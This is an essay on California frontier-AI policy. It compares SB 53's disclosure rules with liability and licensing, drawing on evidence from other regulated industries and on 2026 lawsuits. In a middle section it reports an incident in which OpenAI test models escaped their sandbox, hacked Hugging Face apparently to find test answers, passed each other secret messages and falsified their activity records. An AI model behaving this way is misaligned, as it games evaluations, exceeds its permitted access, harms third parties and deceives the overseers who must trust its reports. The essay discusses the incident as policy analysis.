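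The fullest version of this argument comes from the experts Newsom convened when he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) sets out the conclusions of the group, which was led by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The group did not endorse or oppose any bill. The governor's press release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (Governor of California, 2025), presented its work as a basis for "workable guardrails".

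### Too little known to prescribe

Bommasani and colleagues start from a problem that an international panel of AI experts had called the "evidence dilemma". A legislature that acts early, on thin evidence, may pass rules that turn out to be useless, but if it waits for better evidence, a sudden jump in what models can do may leave no time to respond. They propose laws that generate evidence through measures such as public reporting, protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting incidents.

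The group cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models once in use. An official drafting a safety standard from those disclosures would not have known what most companies were already doing, let alone which of their practices worked. The group also argued that disclosure would cost companies little because they already produce most of the information for their own use.

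The case for disclosure first allows for acting before something goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm, and they counted simulations, testing and historical comparison as evidence. They also warned that early choices are hard to undo. The internet's designers built it for a small community of people who trusted each other, and in 1988 a graduate student's program infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses it exposed persisted because so much had already been built on the original design.

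Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, linked SB 53 to the working group's "trust, but verify" approach. Committee staff who analysed the bill that September called it "very light-touch". Brookings, a Washington think tank, described disclosure as a way to build the "information infrastructure" that later AI policy would need.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 that same month. Its announcement argued a point that the working group had mentioned only briefly: leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but each would be tempted to disclose less as competition grew. A legal duty removes that temptation by binding all of them at once. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this, since a company that already publishes loses little when its rivals must do the same, but that does not make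 the argument wrong.

### How publishing could change what a company does

Suppose a developer announces that outside biologists will test whether each new model could help someone make weapons before the model is released. Before 2026, the developer could have skipped the tests for a model that was running late, and probably nobody outside the company would have known. SB 53 makes the announcement binding, so the attorney general can now seek a penalty if the company skips the tests.

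A disclosure law can also protect employees who report that a company has broken its own safety policy. Bommasani and colleagues noted that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but releasing a model in breach of that policy may not be illegal. Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its framework breaks the law, so employees who report it are protected, but only if they work on critical safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced this limit to late amendments.

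Incident reports should give officials information they lack. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, described a "major knowledge gap" between AI companies and governments, which companies have little reason to close voluntarily. If several developers report the same kind of failure, a legislature can write a rule to address it.

The remaining effects depend on people outside government. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that investors can use a framework to judge how exposed a company is. Businesses that build products on a model can see what risks they may be taking on, and reporters can compare companies' promises. Bommasani and colleagues expected that companies would compete to look safer, in a "race to the top", if somebody independent also checked the disclosures.

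Disclosure can fail if a company's promise is too vague to break, if nobody notices a breach, or if the people who notice can't do anything the company cares about.

### SB 53's first eleven months

SB 53 has now been in force long enough to test the early steps.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers worldwide that have published safety frameworks, based on every public version Zhu could find. The December 2025 assessment mentioned above also covered twelve, so the law does not seem to have prompted any new company to publish. However, Zhu was following companies that made safety commitments around a 2024 summit in Seoul and might have missed a newcomer. Anthropic also wrote a separate document that closely follows SB 53's wording. It went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, and Anthropic has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders cannot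 check Anthropic's list of changes against the texts.

Zhu mainly asked what happens to promises after companies publish them. Zhu compared successive versions commitment by commitment, recording every change to what the company had bound itself to do and whether the company's own account of the revision would have told a reader about it. Eight revisions came with an account, and those accounts would not have told a reader about 252 of the 392 changes (64%). If a general mention of the kind of commitment affected counts as disclosure, the share of undisclosed changes falls to 30%.

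Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 new commitments are included, the share falls to a little under half. Companies were more open about what they tightened than about what they loosened. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Google DeepMind removed a figure from the threshold at which it would treat a model as dangerously good at speeding up AI research. The threshold changed from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024 to "substantially accelerating" compared with "historical rates". Removing the number made the commitment harder to break, but the company announced that it had "sharpened" its thresholds.

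The law has not visibly improved how companies disclose changes. They failed to identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions completed before January 2026 and 67% in the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, and Zhu does not claim otherwise. The percentages are also rough, because Zhu used language models both to code the changes and to check the coding, with no second human reader. The underlying problem is that the statute requires a company to publish its reasons for a material change but not a list of what changed.

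The revision by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, looks worse than that. Zhu found that xAI published no account of the 44 changes it made between December 2025 and June 2026, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Unless xAI published a justification somewhere that Zhu did not look, it seems to have missed SB 53's 30-day deadline.

**Enforcement.** The first public accusation came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3 Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. A regulator would have to decide what OpenAI had meant by the wording of its framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*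 had already warned that what counts as a violation was "legally unclear".

By September, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, had reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was investigating a later incident at OpenAI, but it had reported no penalty under SB 53. California has also sued OpenAI. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that handled the bill, told a hearing on August 10 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

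California has not published any incident report filed under SB 53, and its first annual summary is not due until 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the summary must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The public may therefore learn how many incidents there were but little about each one.

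The incident Bonta is investigating is the best available test of this part of the law. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack inside a closed system, with their safety filters switched off. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found an unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, apparently to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own testing. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part, and that some had left each other secret messages and falsified records of their activity.

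OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and the losses were far below $1 billion.

The law's remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, and the state's reading is less obvious here. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies to tests designed to provoke deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking, although KQED reported that evaluations of this kind are excluded. The harder condition is probably that the deception must materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and people can disagree about whether this one did. The Institute for Law & AI examined the incident under the California, New York and Illinois laws and found the answer "far from clear".

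SB 53 does not require independent review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the hack because OpenAI gave them access. Mission Local reported that they could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

Defenders of disclosure can point to better news from the same summer. After OpenAI went public, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents in which their models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had said a forthcoming model, Astra, reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work on the model until security was stronger. This is close to what the theory predicts, since the company announced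 a limit, reached it, and publicly paused some work. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, now want SB 53 strengthened. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight".

Evidence came out and led to calls for stronger rules, as the working group had hoped. But most of it came from voluntary statements by companies, from the victim of the attack and from the press. OpenAI also had a safety framework before SB 53 existed. From the record, I think the law has made little difference so far, though it is hard to tell.

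### What disclosure has done elsewhere

Economists have studied mandatory disclosure in older industries for decades, and the results are mixed in a useful way.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a well-known success of disclosure. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their last inspection. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) compared the county with the rest of California. It found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

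*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019), found that the fall in illness could not be credited to the grades. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades were introduced, so illness was unusually high at the start and would have fallen anyway. The same analysis found the same "effect" in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Ho was later a senior adviser on the California working group's report.

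The evidence for disclosure is stronger in drinking water. In the late 1990s the federal government began requiring water suppliers to report their water quality and violations to customers every year, and larger suppliers had to mail the report to each household. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. Those that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30–44% and the more serious health violations by 40–57%. Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe later found that some Massachusetts suppliers had avoided violations by taking extra samples to dilute bad results, so recorded violations are an imperfect measure of how clean the water was.

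The closest parallel to SB 53 is the Toxics Release Inventory. Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release, but the reporting law doesn't limit the amount. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the first data release lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day it came out. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Supporters of SB 53 are counting on a similar reaction from investors.

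Companies reported large drops in their emissions over the following years, but government air monitors did not always show them, as Scott de Marchi and Hamilton (2006) found in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*. Ordinary people also reacted less than investors. Linda Bui and Christopher Mayer (2003) found that the data had almost no effect on house prices in Massachusetts.

Disclosure can also fail because the message is too weak. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of cigarettes. From 1966, American packs had to carry a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for that line instead of a stronger one, and they kept their own research on the dangers private. The federal rule also blocked states from going further.

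I draw two lessons from these cases for SB 53. First, grades and water reports gave people a simple result they could understand in seconds, based on a standard the government had already set, so neither was a case of disclosure first. SB 53 has no such standard, and few customers will read its long frameworks. Second, individuals are less able to react to disclosures about AI. Diners can choose another restaurant, but Bommasani and colleagues themselves noted that individuals cannot meaningfully "opt out" of AI's effects on society. That leaves investors, reporters, business customers and the state to react, and all of them depend on companies' self-reported figures.

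### Companies that write their own standard

Critics say SB 53 lets each company decide what it has to do. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) added that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and quoted Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

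The working group's successors have a reply. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, include several people who worked on the California report. They argue that companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state should let them design their own practices and then verify the results. They also say that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and make sure it hears about serious incidents. (Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since joined Anthropic.)

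I find this argument convincing for detailed technical rules. In 2025 no official could have written a good test for whether a model would help build a weapon, and a bad test fixed in law might have been worse than none. I find the argument much less convincing for a general duty to take reasonable care, which SB 1047 contained and SB 53 does not. Courts can judge whether a company was careless before a technical standard exists, as they do for every other kind of new product.

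The defenders' own sources also support stronger requirements than SB 53 contains. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and called third-party assessment "essential". The September amendments removed the audits that would have provided it. A disclosure law can improve on SB 53 without prescribing how to build a model. Zhu suggests requiring companies to list each material change to their commitments and say whether it strengthens or weakens them. This would take little work, since the company already knows what it changed.

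Wiener has defended SB 53 but also regretted the compromise. In July 2026 he told KQED that he had worked with Newsom on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". By September he was telling Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. These positions are compatible, because SB 53 may have been the best law available in 2025 even if another law would have been a better starting point.

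### Compelled warnings and free speech

The other main objection is constitutional. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and a disclosure law compels companies to speak.

Courts tend to accept mandatory statements about a product when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not "unduly burdensome", according to Bommasani and colleagues' summary of the case law. They are less likely to accept a requirement that a company give an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. The same court blocked a requirement that online businesses report on how their services might harm children, because it forced them to offer opinions on a contested subject.

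That second ruling makes SB 53 harder to defend, because the law requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries. Supporters can answer that most of the content is factual, such as whether the company ran a test, what the result was, and whether an outsider took part. They can also point out that companies write their own frameworks in their own words. These arguments work well for test results and incident reports but less well for the judgement that a risk is acceptable, so a company challenging the law would probably start with that judgement.

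In New York, the objection has just stopped a far more modest bill. The legislature voted almost unanimously in 2026 to make generative AI services display a notice that their output "may be inaccurate". Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and state senator Kirsten Gonzalez proposed the bill after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. Governor Hochul vetoed it on November 20, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), published by the news site Gothamist.

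Hochul wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails", but that this bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach". It would have covered artistic and expressive work that nobody expects to be factual, and so might have breached free-speech protections. Trade groups representing companies such as OpenAI and Meta had made the constitutional argument to her, and Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied on the bill.

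The free-speech problem seems to me to come from the bill's scope. "May be inaccurate" is about as factual and uncontroversial as a warning can be for a chatbot that answers questions, and ChatGPT already displays such a warning. The same notice makes little sense on a tool that writes short stories. A bill limited to services that answer factual questions would meet most of Hochul's stated objection. It would still cover X's chatbot Grok, which, Campbell reported, puts its warning in the terms of service instead of on the screen where people type.

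The veto also weakens a practical argument for starting with disclosure, that governors will sign it. Hochul had signed the much longer RAISE Act eleven months earlier, after negotiating its contents, but she rejected a one-sentence notice that companies could have added in an afternoon. Vanel said he had already worked with the industry on flexible wording, and he hopes to reach a compromise with the governor's office in 2027.

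## The case for liability

Disclosure changes what a company does only if somebody outside reads it and reacts. Supporters of liability argue that a company that has to pay for harm has a reason to find the cheapest precautions that work, and to keep looking for better ones, even if nobody reads its safety plan. They therefore think a successor bill without liability has lost its main incentive. SB 53, for example, does not make a developer pay for a disaster caused by the weakness of a safety promise it kept.

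### Why paying for harm might make companies careful

The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). A state can set safety rules for companies in advance or make them pay for harm afterwards. Companies usually know more than officials about the risks of their products and the cost of reducing them, and liability leaves safety decisions to them. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check every company. But a company may not have enough money to pay for the harm it causes, or it may escape a lawsuit because victims cannot show who hurt them. Shavell thought both problems favoured regulation.

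The California working group argued that officials knew too little about frontier models to write detailed rules. Shavell prefers liability mainly for the same reason. A legislature can decide who pays if a developer's tests were inadequate, even if it cannot specify which tests the developer should run.

Liability comes in two main forms. Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. Economists usually treat a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to some defective products. Strict liability gives a company an extra reason to consider whether to do something dangerous at all, because it pays even for accidents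 that happen despite its care.

Under either rule, the injured person normally has to prove causation. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to help write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital would have to show that the chatbot's help made a real difference to the attack and that the developer could have foreseen this kind of misuse. If the criminal also used a search engine and two rival chatbots, the claim might fail even if the developer had been careless.

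Evidence from other fields suggests that liability does encourage safety, but unevenly. American employers must insure their workers against injury. The insurance pays regardless of fault and tends to cost more for employers with worse records. *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation* (Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi, 1989) estimated that workplace deaths would be more than 20% higher without it. In medicine, *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, 2016) found no sign that care got worse when states capped damages, though it did seem to improve where states began holding doctors to a higher standard. Workplace injuries are common enough for an insurer to notice a careless employer and raise its premium. Insurers have no such record of AI catastrophes, so the workplace result probably overstates how well liability would prevent them.

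### When the company cannot pay

A defendant is "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay what a court awards. Shavell worked out the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). The example of a hypothetical developer shows how they arise.

A developer is about to release a model that has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage. More testing and security work would cost $30 million and cut the chance to 1%. The work would prevent $100 million of expected damage (1% of $10 billion), so it is well worth doing.

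Suppose the developer is strictly liable and has at least $10 billion. If it skips the work, it will pay $200 million on average (2% of $10 billion). If it does the work, it will spend $30 million and pay another $100 million on average, for a total of $130 million, so it does the work.

Now suppose the developer has only $2 billion. An accident would bankrupt it, and it would never pay for the other $8 billion of damage. Skipping the work would therefore cost it $40 million on average, while doing the work would cost $50 million, so a developer that cares only about money would skip it.

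Negligence works better because a developer that takes due care owes nothing even if the accident happens. The table gives the developer's average cost for each choice, assuming courts judge care correctly and victims can prove their case.

| Developer's assets | Skips the work (either rule) | Does the work, strict liability | Does the work, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $200 million | $130 million | $30 million |
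| $2 billion | $40 million | $50 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | $40 million | $30 million |

In this example, a developer has too little incentive to do the work if its assets are below $3 billion under strict liability or $1.5 billion under negligence. Difficulty proving a case weakens the incentive in the same way as a lack of assets. If victims could prove their case only half the time, skipping the work would cost the $2 billion developer $20 million, and it would skip the work even under negligence.

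The biggest AI companies could pay for a $10 billion accident, but none could pay for a pandemic, which might cost trillions. A company that risks causing one is in the same position as the small developer in the table.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed strict liability for the most advanced models in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Developers would have to carry insurance, and courts would award punitive damages (an amount on top of the victim's loss) in smaller cases where the same failure could have led to a disaster too big to compensate. Developers would then pay for the risk of a large accident through their premiums and the punitive damages in smaller cases.

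Much of this would need new law. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional, so the award after a near miss that caused little harm would probably stay small.

### What SB 1047's clause would have added

People in California can already sue a company that injures them through carelessness. Since 1872, the state's Civil Code has made people responsible for harm they cause by a lack of ordinary care. In a RAND report, *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey concluded that this kind of law creates a significant legal risk for developers that take too few precautions, although how courts will apply it to AI is uncertain.

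SB 1047 would have written a duty of reasonable care into statute and let the attorney general enforce it. It would not have created strict liability or required insurance.

| Question | Existing California law | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a developer protect strangers from misuse of its model? | A court would decide, case by case | Yes, for critical harms |
| What counts as reasonable care? | Judge and jury decide | The same, with a list of things to weigh |
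| Can anyone act before an injury? | Not for negligence; sometimes under other laws | The attorney general could seek a court order |
| Can the state claim damages? | Mainly for its own losses | Yes, with punitive damages available |
| Can a company hide behind a subsidiary? | Courts can look past it in cases of abuse | Courts had to disregard structures meant to avoid liability |
| Can injured people sue? | Yes | Unchanged |
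| Who must prove causation in their suits? | The injured person | Unchanged |

The duty of care was probably SB 1047's most valuable addition. In an ordinary negligence case, a developer's lawyers could argue that the company owed no duty to strangers harmed by someone else's use of its model. That argument might succeed, and even if it failed, it would take time to resolve. The bill would have ruled it out in cases the state brought over critical harms.

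The power to claim damages might also have let the attorney general recover some losses that businesses could not recover by suing for negligence. In 2019 the California Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon could not recover their lost income this way, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. An AI-run attack on a payment network would cause mostly that kind of loss.

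SB 1047 might also have helped injured people indirectly. California courts presume that someone who broke a safety law was negligent if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. A victim could have tried to invoke this presumption against a developer that violated SB 1047. SB 53 helps victims less, because a developer can comply with it even if its safety plan is weak.

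### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit in San Francisco now raises the question of whether older laws can fill the gap. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over that summer's attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company lost control of its AI agents (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code's section on public nuisance, which lets officials act against conditions that interfere with the rights of a whole community. It does not cite SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because a breach of another law can count as the "unlawful"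 practice in an unfair competition claim, but press accounts of the filing describe no SB 53 claim.

The alleged facts would fit a claim under SB 53. The state accuses OpenAI of failing "to comply with its own internal policies". According to the AI-assisted summary in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), those policies include the continuous monitoring called for in OpenAI's published safety plan, the Preparedness Framework. SB 53 covers such a breach, but the state can seek only a civil penalty under it. The older laws also allow court orders, which may be why Bonta chose them.

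The state wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. Barmann reported that the state is also seeking monetary damages, though the complaint's title lists only abatement, an injunction, civil penalties and other equitable relief.

The Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the maximum would be $400,000. But courts can count many more violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, with each piece of misleading marketing counted as a violation. Nuisance claims can also be expensive. In 2019 three companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle California's long-running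 nuisance case over lead paint.

The suit therefore shows that the state can seek some of the same remedies in court without SB 1047, though the bill would have given it an easier start. Bonta now has to persuade a judge that the way a company tests software inside its own systems can be a public nuisance, or that it was an unfair practice or misled the public. Under SB 1047 he could have started from a written duty to take reasonable care, but he would still have had to show that these incidents posed an unreasonable risk of a critical harm.

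SB 1047 would also have given the attorney general better information by entitling him to OpenAI's unredacted safety plan and audit report on request. His office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI replied with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026).

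An OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court had ruled on the suit by late November. *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post from November 23, mentions no step after the filing.

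Others are trying older laws too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) reported that the state pleaded negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance as well as consumer protection claims, so Florida is testing ordinary accident law more directly than California is. On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they have lost money or property, and they cannot collect damages, so the most the nonprofits can realistically win is a court order.

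### Bills to widen liability and bills to limit it

California enacted AB 316 in 2025, which stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it was careful or that something else caused the harm. A Rhode Island bill introduced that year, S 358, would have gone much further by making developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who were not using the model.

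U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue over defective designs and inadequate warnings. That would settle whether product liability law covers software, a question courts have struggled with. A House Democrat has since drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Democrats were preparing further liability proposals after winning both chambers in November 2026, according to EconoTimes's *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

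Other bills would protect developers from some lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would give a developer immunity from lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make while using its product. The developer would have to publish the product's specifications and known limits, and would lose immunity if it acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. An Illinois bill that OpenAI supported in 2026, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers even from suits over mass deaths if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

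As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence against injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified them. The measure that became law sets standards for auditors, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost. Newsom's expert panel made its recommendations in November 2026, and none of the main ones listed in the article would create liability.

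The value of a liability shield depends on its conditions. If a developer has to pass a demanding outside inspection to qualify, the inspection may do more for safety than the lawsuits it replaces, particularly for companies that could not pay damages anyway. If the developer only has to publish documents, it gives up almost nothing in return for the shield. In the worked example, a careless but shielded developer would pay nothing for skipping the $30 million of safety work, however much money it had.

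Federal bills could also change what states are allowed to do. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Supporters of liability would lose a great deal if "state AI laws" included ordinary negligence suits, but little otherwise. In June, a bipartisan House draft proposed a three-year ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI bill when Bonta sued.

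### Objections

Critics say liability is too uncertain to guide anyone, because a jury decides what counted as reasonable care only after an accident, when the danger looks obvious. AI adds to the uncertainty. The National Law Review points out that the usual tests for a defective design depend on identifying a specific flaw and a feasible alternative, but developers often cannot trace a chatbot's answer to a particular piece of programming.

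That is a serious problem for some cases, such as a single bad answer from a chatbot, but it matters less when the complaint is about the developer's conduct. A jury can decide whether OpenAI should have watched its models more closely without an explanation of their inner workings. Juries in New Mexico and California have already found against Meta over how it designed its social media platforms. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* explains that they did not have to decide whether Meta was responsible for what any one predator posted. The New Mexico jury also saw internal warnings that the state's investigation had uncovered. SB 1047's list of factors would have made the standard a little more predictable, so removing the clause left developers with more uncertainty.

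Open-source developers have a stronger objection because they cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded, and they may earn nothing from them. Fei-Fei Li, who later co-led Newsom's working group, wrote in *Fortune* in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models. If a developer pays for all the harm a free model causes but receives none of the benefit, it may not release a model that would have done more good than harm.

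SB 1047 only partly addressed this concern. Its cost thresholds protected hobbyists and most universities, and its shutdown duty did not cover downloaded copies. But a large company releasing a frontier model for free would still have had to take reasonable care. A negligence standard burdens such a company less than strict liability would, because a court can weigh a free model's benefits when deciding what was reasonable. Still, releasing a model that nobody can recall carries risks, and it's hard to see why the developer should never have to justify that choice.

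The remaining objection is that some harms are too large for courts to remedy, or reach court too late. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the US Supreme Court cut the award to about $500 million in 2008. AI companies now release new models every few months, so they would learn very little from a penalty imposed nineteen years after the harm. A large enough catastrophe might also bankrupt the developer and kill many of the victims.

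Compulsory insurance would help with the bankruptcy problem. American nuclear plant operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. But the law caps the operators' liability at roughly that amount, so damage beyond it falls on the public unless Congress finds the money elsewhere. Insurers might also struggle to set a premium for a kind of accident that has never happened.

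Shavell concluded that a state should usually combine liability with safety rules set in advance, and rely more on the rules where the harm could exceed what the company owns. That is a good argument against relying on SB 1047's liability clause to prevent a pandemic, but it does little to justify dropping the clause. The clause would have worked best on accidents costing hundreds of millions or low billions of dollars. A large developer can pay for accidents of that size, and SB 53 does not make it do so.

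## The case for licensing, audits and the power to stop

Supporters of licensing and mandatory audits focus on harms too large for any company to pay for. They argue that if one failure could kill thousands of people, a published plan will not prevent it and a court award will come too late. They therefore want someone outside the company to have the power to examine the model and block its release.

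Suppose a developer worth $500 billion is ready to release a model that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of helping someone start a pandemic costing $10 trillion. Two more months of testing and security work would halve the risk and cost the developer $1 billion in lost sales. The work would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so halving the risk saves it only $250 million on average (0.05% of $500 billion). If it cares only about money, it will release the model now. Publishing its risk estimate would change that decision only if the reaction from investors and customers cost it more than the $750 million difference. A reviewer with the power to block the release and no stake in the sales would make it do the extra work first.

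The example works only if the reviewer can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a negligible one, and nobody can yet measure such odds reliably. Supporters can answer that the developer faces the same uncertainty, decides anyway, and has a billion dollars at stake.

Drug approval offers a precedent. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because its distributor had not shown that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but fewer than 20 in the United States, where doctors had received trial samples.

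### Five degrees of outside control

The table lists five instruments, roughly in order of how much each can force on a company, and what each needs from the state.

| Instrument | What it does | Staff | Expertise | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary evaluation | A company invites outsiders to test its model | None | None | Whatever the company grants the outsiders |
| Registered auditors | The state decides who may sell audits and how they must behave | A small office for applications and complaints | Professional conduct | Auditors' records |
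| Mandatory audit | A company must hire an auditor | People to read the reports, and lawyers | Enough to recognise a poor audit | Full audit reports |
| Approval before release | No release without consent from the state or a body it recognises | Reviewers for every covered model | Close to the developer's own | The model, its safeguards and all test results |
| Emergency shutdown order | Officials can stop a model already in use | A team on call at all hours | Enough to judge an incident within hours | Immediate reports from the developer |

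SB 1047 as passed included a mandatory audit but not approval before release.

California's Government Operations Agency estimated that even a modest measure, registering auditors, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The estimate appears in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analysed an early version of the state's auditor bill.

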